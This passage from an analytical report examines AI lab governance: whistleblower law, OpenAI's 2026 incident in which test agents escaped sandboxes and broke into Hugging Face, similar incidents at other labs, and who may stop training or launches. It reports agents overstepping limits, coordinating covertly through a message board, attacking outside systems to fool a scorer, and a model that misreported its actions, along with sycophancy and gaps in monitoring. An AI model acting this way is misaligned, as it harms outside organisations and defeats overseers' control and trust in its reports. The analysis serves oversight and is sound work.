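The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee deciding whether to raise a concern knows that three safety researchers suddenly lost their jobs but doesn't know the details of the investigation, so she may keep quiet about something the company would have wanted to hear. The letter's claim that this is already happening is plausible, but it comes from people who no longer work there. OpenAI could check by running an anonymous survey and comparing how many concerns staff raised before and after October. It would need to publish the results, or let someone independent see them, for outsiders to believe them.

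### Whistleblower rules and internal reporting

Some researchers cited in Deng and colleagues' review want staff to have a way to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. California and the European Union now have rules for frontier labs that cover both internal and external reporting.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe her report. If she shows in court that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

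Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and pass reports to the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. These requirements address one of the problems in the interview studies, where a concern could stop with a middle manager who never replied.

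The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should promote a healthy attitude to risk. For example, staff should be able to challenge decisions about risk, know where to report a concern and say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable doing so. Companies should also act on the reports, remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

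| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on frontier developers | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show compliance with the AI Act |
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone with information from work done for the company |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 | Systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models |
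| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The competent authorities, with internal channels as well |
| What the company must do inside | Large developers: anonymous channel, monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors | Keep channels in use and act on reports, as signs of a healthy attitude to risk |

SB 53 covers only a small part of what worries people in AI companies. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't protect a specialist who finds that a bank's assistant mistreats some customers, or an engineer at a frontier lab who notices a danger but whose job doesn't include managing catastrophic risks. Other employment laws may protect them, particularly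 if they report something illegal.

This part of SB 53 protects employees only if they report to a manager, an authorized colleague or the government. An employee who shares confidential information with a private safety organization can't rely on it, however serious the danger. It would probably not have protected the sharing that reportedly led to the OpenAI dismissals. Employees may also doubt that any of the permitted recipients will understand a technical problem as quickly as an outside specialist would.

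Nobody yet knows whether either set of rules has changed what companies do. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of employees' reports. The number of reports will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that labs have become more dangerous or that employees are less afraid to report. It would be more useful to know how many reports led a company to change a decision, how long the employees who made them waited for an answer, and whether those employees still had their jobs a year later.

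Even a perfect reporting law would not give staff any more power over the product. It can protect them from some of the personal risk that Ali and colleagues described and make sure that a director reads their concerns, but the director may still decide to launch.

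## What did OpenAI miss before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

Warnings can also fail when they reach people who have the power to act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had first seen agents breaking the rules about six weeks earlier and had since investigated related activity twice, but the testing continued. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the dates of these decisions but seldom the reasons, so outsiders have to infer them.

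The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access, but they escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. To get a better test score, they then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

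### Six weeks of decisions

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, some agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of prohibited internet access.

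The report doesn't name this team or say whom it told. The team may have seen only a minor fault in an experiment, since the models were unreleased and nobody outside had complained. OpenAI's later investigation found that other agents had done something worse on the same day, using strangers' login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. Nothing in the report suggests that staff knew this in May.

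On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This alarm worked, and the responders correctly identified the source. They may have let the run continue because hacking alerts are expected during a hacking test. But they had also learned that agents meant to work alone were sharing information, so the test no longer measured what one agent could do. That was a good reason to pause, even if nobody imagined an attack on another company. A longer investigation might also have found that the agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

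The agents kept that access for more than a week. Late on July 4, their activity crashed the service, and the next day responders discovered the compromise. This time they acted quickly, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the flaw they had found and reporting it to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

One team had seen the message board in May, and the June responders had identified it, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. Rebuilding the service wiped the board only as a side effect. The leaders could therefore believe that they had found and fixed a software flaw, after which it is normal to resume work.

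But the research model had been trained with access to the message board and the internet, so it could have learned to use both, and repairing the package service could not change that. Like the dashboard developers who closed 56 tickets after a penetration test, the responders fixed the faults on their list but not the cause. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

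Nobody at OpenAI knew about the main intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening, between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI announced its involvement a day later.

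### Weaknesses in how OpenAI worked

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for the package service, which makes it harder to keep agents apart or to tell which one did what. The appeal of a shared login is understandable, since the agents needed software packages and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at a time. The agents used the login to run their message board in May and as a starting point for gaining administrator access in June.

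Once OpenAI treated the problem as an emergency, it rebuilt the service without the shared login and had it running in under six hours. The change was apparently not very hard, although an emergency gets attention that routine maintenance doesn't. Making it earlier might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents set up their second message board without a login.

OpenAI also monitored its models less closely in research than in some other uses. Its products have filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions that steer the model, and in some cases a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI turned the filters off for the hacking tests because the filters would have kept it from seeing what the models could do.

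That is a sound reason to remove a filter, but it doesn't apply to a monitor that only observes. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in.

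OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one. Staff also have to act on an alert, and when they received one on June 27, they let the run continue.

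The signals also didn't fall clearly within either security or alignment research. Security staff look for ways into a system and close them, while alignment researchers study why a model does things its developers didn't intend. Security staff could mistake a note left in a package service for harmless clutter, and alignment researchers could mistake it for a training oddity. Together they might have recognised that a model was learning to get round its restrictions. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. Mink and colleagues found the same kind of gap between teams in ordinary companies.

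### Was it foreseeable?

OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorization. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" but the models' abilities had changed. His account suggests that OpenAI followed a practice that had been safe for years and became unsafe with little warning. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat as agents improve.

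Others see a more ordinary failure. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security teams, points to gaps in monitoring and governance and to warning signs that OpenAI missed. Stephen Casper, a public policy professor at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only now started monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions. He told Scientific American that such monitoring should be standard. Robinson, the safety employee who resigned in October, blamed the company's whole method of learning from failures.

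The argument that the risk was new is fairly strong for May but weak for July 7. By then, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, pass messages and take over an internal service. They could have suspected that the same agents might try to get out again, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face. Standard isolation might still have failed, since the agents used previously unknown flaws. The case for standard incident response is stronger, because a basic review of earlier alerts before restarting would have brought the message board to the leaders' attention.

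The choice of tasks also increased the risk. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and the test's creators had suspected that some were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Cybersecurity Dive that giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks had "essentially triggered" the incident.

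That goes a little too far, because an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible, and a test needs hard tasks to detect new abilities. The agents also had a lot of time, and the longer they worked on the tasks, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task seems broken.

**Hindsight bias**, the tendency to think that people should have seen an outcome coming once we know what it was, makes all these decisions look worse. Anyone who reads the report knows that the June 27 alert mattered, but the on-call staff saw it among other alerts. Their advice was unremarkable if 99 of 100 similar alerts that summer had come to nothing, but careless if three of only five had led to something serious. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts there were or how many proved serious.

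OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should have". The blog post's wording is a clearer admission of fault, but OpenAI wrote both documents after it knew the outcome.

It is fairer to judge each decision by what people knew at the time. There is too little information to blame the team that saw the agents in May. The advice of June 27 is questionable, because the responders knew that agents had broken the isolation that the test depended on. The restart on July 7 is hard to defend as a company decision, although whoever approved it may not have known about the message board. The main fault was probably in how the company passed on what its staff had learned, and replacing one careless person wouldn't fix that.

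More signs came to light in the autumn. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on his blog, lists reports that OpenAI's agents had also exchanged messages on public wikis and, in May, attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. These reports make the behaviour look less like a one-off, but they don't show that OpenAI ignored more warnings, because it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed the activity.

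### What METR and Redwood Research examined

OpenAI invited in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at the company. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, nearly all from July 7 to 13.

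About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any they had obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer.

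The researchers disclose several limits to their review. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though the researchers say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

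More importantly, the review's agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and the earlier incidents in training. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it contains almost nothing about the staff's actions. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it doesn't say whether those findings included the decisions of June 27 and July 7. OpenAI's report also omits the instructions the company gave the agents, as Forlini points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

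### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims it managed to contact.

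These agents did not have to break out, because they already had internet access. Irregular, a company that runs tests for several labs, had left it open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access, so it assumed, at least at first, that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, and another stopped.

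Spot checks would probably have missed the six runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the runs had finished.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, how it set up the test environment. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this effort "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Anthropic also found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar mistake on June 27.

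Meta disclosed its own case on August 5. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had reported. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta two days later with concerns that included how the company authorizes tests with reduced safeguards. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during tests by Irregular in May.

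These labs used the same contractor, so their incidents weren't independent mistakes. But each lab could have checked that the environment was sealed before running a model in it, and apparently none checked well enough. Like OpenAI, they seem to have treated tests as safer than products, even though the test versions of their models had fewer restrictions.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's technical report lists many reforms under "Changes made", but describes a good number as still in progress. The table shows the status of the main reforms on August 26, according to OpenAI.

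| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring when models use tools in training or tests | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Alerts that page researchers and security engineers | In place |
| A pause if staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In place for the most severe alerts, as an expectation |
| Blocking routes from research systems to the internet | In place for some high-risk work, still expanding |
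| A tool to stop all tests of one kind at once | In development |
| An automatic stop if staff don't answer a page | In development |
| Rules on which teams respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Promised |

The 30-minute rule is the most interesting of these because it changes the default when people are unsure. Staff must now pause the activity unless they establish that an alert is a false positive, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

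The rule could have limited the damage on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within half an hour of detecting a problem, so with another half hour to investigate, they would have paused the runs by about 13:03. The agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. (The rule applies to alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, whereas the July 19 alert came from another tool.)

The rule is less certain to have helped on June 27, because the responders had worked out what was going on. They could have cleared the alert and let the run continue if "false positive" means that there is no outside attacker, but they would have had to pause if it means that no agent has crossed a boundary. OpenAI plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round restrictions and unauthorized coordination between agents. That list would have covered what the responders found.

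If too many alerts are wrong, staff may stop trusting them, as with Google's code warnings. A tired responder with 29 minutes gone may then dismiss an alert as false because that is easier. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else review a sample of the dismissed alerts.

There is little evidence yet of how the changes work in practice. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately when models go online without permission, according to a news report that Willison quotes. No outside reviewer has published a test of the new system. In August, the company was still deciding who may approve a restart like the one that let the agents resume work on July 7.

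## Who should have the power to stop a training run or a launch?

Someone at OpenAI approved the July 7 restart. Decision rights are the rules for who may approve, pause or stop work like this. Companies apply them at gates, points where work may not continue until a named person or body approves it. The leading labs have published rules for their most dangerous models, which normally leave the final decision to people inside the company.

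### Who decides at three labs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

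In September 2024, Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that the committee would have the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. When Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, the terms gave the committee power to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan, considers the most important term to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

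However, a board committee depends on what staff tell it. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The committee gained some expertise a month later, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's centre for AI standards.

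Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide what each Risk Report means for training and deployment. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Staff experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft before the two officers decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officers send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses most of its directors. The board and the Trust normally receive the report only after the two officers have approved it.

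The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. This extra check is sensible because a company that fears its rivals will be tempted to use that argument. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether a report counts as relying heavily on it.

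Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025, leaves approval to corporate governance bodies. It gives three internal councils as examples, so an outsider can't tell which would make the final decision on a particular model.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
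| Anthropic | Staff experts and, for some reports, outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, whose approval is compulsory only when the case relies on rivals' risks |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | One or more internal councils | The framework names no separate body |

These arrangements cover severe risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. These bodies may never review a product that flatters its users or treats some of them unfairly.

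### Further training, internal use and public release

A lab can require approval before it continues training a model, before its staff start using the model, and before customers do.

The **training gate** is the hardest to design because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. But a lab can test copies saved partway through a run and check whether its training computers are secure enough for the abilities the model might develop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also held back some large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path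 to Astra* reports that the company restarted the largest paused run on August 28, after setting new security and safety requirements, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

At the **internal-use gate**, the lab decides whether employees and their automated systems may use a model. OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block internal use of Astra and similar models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes a review before internal deployment.

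The **release gate** is the most familiar kind, but a company with no other gate would miss some of its riskiest models. Anthropic's August report disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 that the company had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the only gate were at release, nobody would have had to approve Model 2 or the research model that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

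An unreleased model can attack outsiders during a test, as several labs' models did, and someone could steal it. Anthropic also warns in its policy that a misaligned model used inside a lab could influence both the training of its successors and the evidence the lab uses to judge whether they are safe. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name a particular one.

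Some users, such as contractors, fall between a lab's own staff and the public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Contractors are a larger and less closely supervised group than a lab's own researchers. A lab therefore has to define who counts as internal, or a model may reach thousands of people without anyone approving it.

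Part of Anthropic's policy on internal models requires the company to disclose risks rather than get permission. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This helps outsiders, but a model can do a lot of work in a month, so blocking a risky launch depends on the review before deployment.

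More gates also cause more delays. A lab can limit these by requiring the training gate only for large runs and for changes that give a model new access, such as an internet connection.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

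OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

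The trial could not have caught the problem, because people often enjoy flattery. The testers had better evidence, but it was only an impression, and the numbers were good. The launch process gave their impression no power to stop the launch, so nobody had to overrule a formal objection.

OpenAI then changed its rules to require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block one. It promised to block a launch over such problems even if testers' judgement was the only evidence of them and user trials looked good.

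Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that could handle more complex tasks with less human help. It was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

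OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead with the release, since a company would like to have something new to show at its annual developer conference. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that news of the cancellation came a day before the conference.

The 2025 rules may have helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that misreports its actions is close to the deception that OpenAI had promised to treat as a blocking problem. But the evidence against Astra was much stronger than the evidence against the GPT-4o update. Astra had failed tests that OpenAI already ran, and a company could reasonably have stopped it under the old rules too, so the decision doesn't show that the new rules worked. A model that scores well but makes a few testers uneasy will be a harder test of them.

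Circumstances also made the launch easier to cancel. The Hugging Face break-in was two months old, and OpenAI had just disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. A bad launch then would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI also had other new products to sell, so it had less to lose by waiting than a lab whose newest model was a year old. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more models the week before the cancellation.

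Cancelling a launch protects only the public, since the lab can still use the model internally. A model that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did is a poor choice for work on the lab's own code, so a lab that blocks its release should also reconsider using it internally.

### The case for independent reviewers

In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should adopt an arrangement that banks and other large firms already use, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line is the researchers and product managers who create the risk and must manage it day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise the first line and check its work. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead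 of to management.

At a frontier lab, the first line might test a model for hacking ability, and the second might challenge the choice of tests. An auditor would not repeat the tests but would check whether the lab ran every test it promised, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and what happened to the objections. After the alert of June 27, an auditor at OpenAI could have asked why the team that had seen the message board in May was not part of the response.

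In another paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that audit would give the board a more accurate view of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to approach. He acknowledges that it adds friction, that senior managers may win the auditors over, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious in a field where good practice changes every few months. Both papers rely on experience in other industries, and neither measures the effect of audit in an AI company.

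A second reviewer helps most when she catches problems that a model's builders miss. Suppose the builders and the reviewer each miss 30% of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of serious problems get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If the reviewer relies on the builders' summary and misses everything they missed, the figure stays at 30%. A second veto also blocks more safe launches. If each party wrongly objects to one safe launch in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they hold up 19% of safe launches (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

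An outside reviewer can also find out how much evidence supports a decision. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge how well the company's models could do AI research, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. Those employees are well informed and may be right, but they work for the company whose plans depend on the answer.

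Reviews like this don't give the reviewers a veto. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and the company asks them to comment within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already made their decision. Anthropic says it would like the outside review to finish before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this.

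In September 2026, Anthropic went further and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to require such evaluators across the industry. He describes them as having access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), which could let them notice a problem months before it appeared in a report. But unless they also have some power over decisions, they will be in much the same position as the internal specialists whose warnings are ignored.

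### What the EU code requires

The EU code of practice contains something very close to the three lines. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organization. The code distinguishes four responsibilities, and treats a company as having met this duty if it assigns them roughly as follows:

- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
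- **Ownership**, which means managing the risks, goes to the executives who run research and product development, and through them to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, which means checking that the whole process works, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

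Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without enough computing power, a team that tests models may have to compete for chips with the teams that train them.

The code's main strength is that it separates the executive who monitors a risk from the executives who profit from taking it. It doesn't require that the monitoring executive be able to stop a launch. A company that has signed the code may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but the company itself decides whether they are.

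Signing the code also doesn't oblige a lab to rebuild its decision process. In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its public summary under the code and as the framework that California law requires. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Leadership still makes the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

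### The case for leaving decisions with the builders

The people who build a model know things that no reviewer can pick up from a report, such as which test results surprised them, which parts of the training data they rushed, and which failures disappeared for no clear reason. Even the security engineer in Tuladhar and colleagues' study sometimes proposed fixes that didn't suit his own team's product. A reviewer who sees a model for two weeks would probably make that mistake more often.

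Builders can also act faster. The agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems on July 19 did much of their damage within three hours of the first alert, and a committee that needs a day to meet could not have prevented that damage.

Independent review can also distort judgement. A reviewer who is blamed for accidents but not for delays has a reason to block too much, including launches that would have benefited patients or customers. Builders may also look less carefully for problems if they expect a reviewer to catch them later.

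These are good arguments for letting builders stop work, but weaker ones for letting them alone decide whether to continue. Stopping a training run in an emergency requires speed and local knowledge, and a mistaken stop usually wastes only some computing time. The decision to restart can wait for someone who has no deadline and can ask what other teams have seen. On July 7, someone who wasn't involved in the hacking tests would have had more reason to review the earlier alerts than a team that wanted its results.

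A lab could let any researcher or on-call engineer pause a run, and require approval from someone outside the project to resume it. For a launch, the builders would make the case for launching, and someone who doesn't report to the product's managers would have to agree. The lab could limit the delay by setting a deadline for that person's answer, as long as silence doesn't count as approval.

### What makes a veto real

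Someone with a formal veto may still be unable to use it, so the first thing to check is the **default**, meaning what happens if nobody decides or nobody is sure. Under a new OpenAI rule, the default is to stop, because staff must pause a run if they can't clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out that the model had critical abilities. It still released the model on September 3, with stronger protections against misuse, as its first at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

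Anthropic, by contrast, has narrowed its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, and then only until it loses that lead.

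The argument has some merit, since a pause by one lab might do little for the world if a less careful lab took its place. But the new rule is much harder for employees to enforce. Under the old rule, an employee could point to a missing protection and say that work had to stop. Now she also has to show where competitors stand, and the company's leaders know far more about that than she does.

The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should, and the company has done so. In August 2026, it was insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Amodei had revealed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026,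 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These are substantial steps, but the company's leaders can choose to resume without meeting any written condition.

**Written thresholds** limit this freedom, but they work badly for anything hard to measure. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation. In the policy's example, a normal year makes the effective scale of AI development nine times larger, so a year at double the pace would make it 81 times larger (9 × 9). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, before the company declared the threshold met, METR calculated that figures in the private version of its August report implied a pace 1.97 times the normal one. At that pace, the growth in the example would be about 76 times instead of 81, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough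 to tell the two apart.

METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had revised the definition in April and July, and it admits in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Meeting the threshold triggers extra duties under the policy, including outside review of some reports, so the people who make this close judgment also influence which duties apply.

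A vague threshold is still better than none, because the company has to explain why it decided that a model did or didn't meet it. A lab can also add simpler thresholds that leave less room for argument. For example, it could rule out launching any model that does worse than its predecessor at staying within its permissions, a test GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed.

**Pay and promotion** can also compromise a reviewer's independence. Anthropic's policy excludes outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It sets no such condition for the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose approval carries more weight. Shares are a particular problem when a lab is preparing to go public, because a delayed launch could reduce the value of everyone's holdings, including the reviewer's. A lab could pay its reviewers in cash, have a board committee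 set their salaries, and keep executives whose products they might block from deciding their promotions.

Finally, a company needs a **record of overrides** listing, for each disputed decision, what the reviewers recommended, who went against the advice, why, and what happened afterwards. Anthropic does part of this when it sends internal criticism of a Risk Report to the board and the Trust. It has also published a list of its own lapses, such as a round of tests finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). About once a year, it commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right.

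A record makes an override riskier for the executive, who has to sign a reason that others may read after an accident. It also helps a company learn whose judgement to trust. With a few years of entries, OpenAI could have looked up in April 2025 how often its testers' vague misgivings had turned out to be justified.

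## How could a company build a review process and test whether it works?

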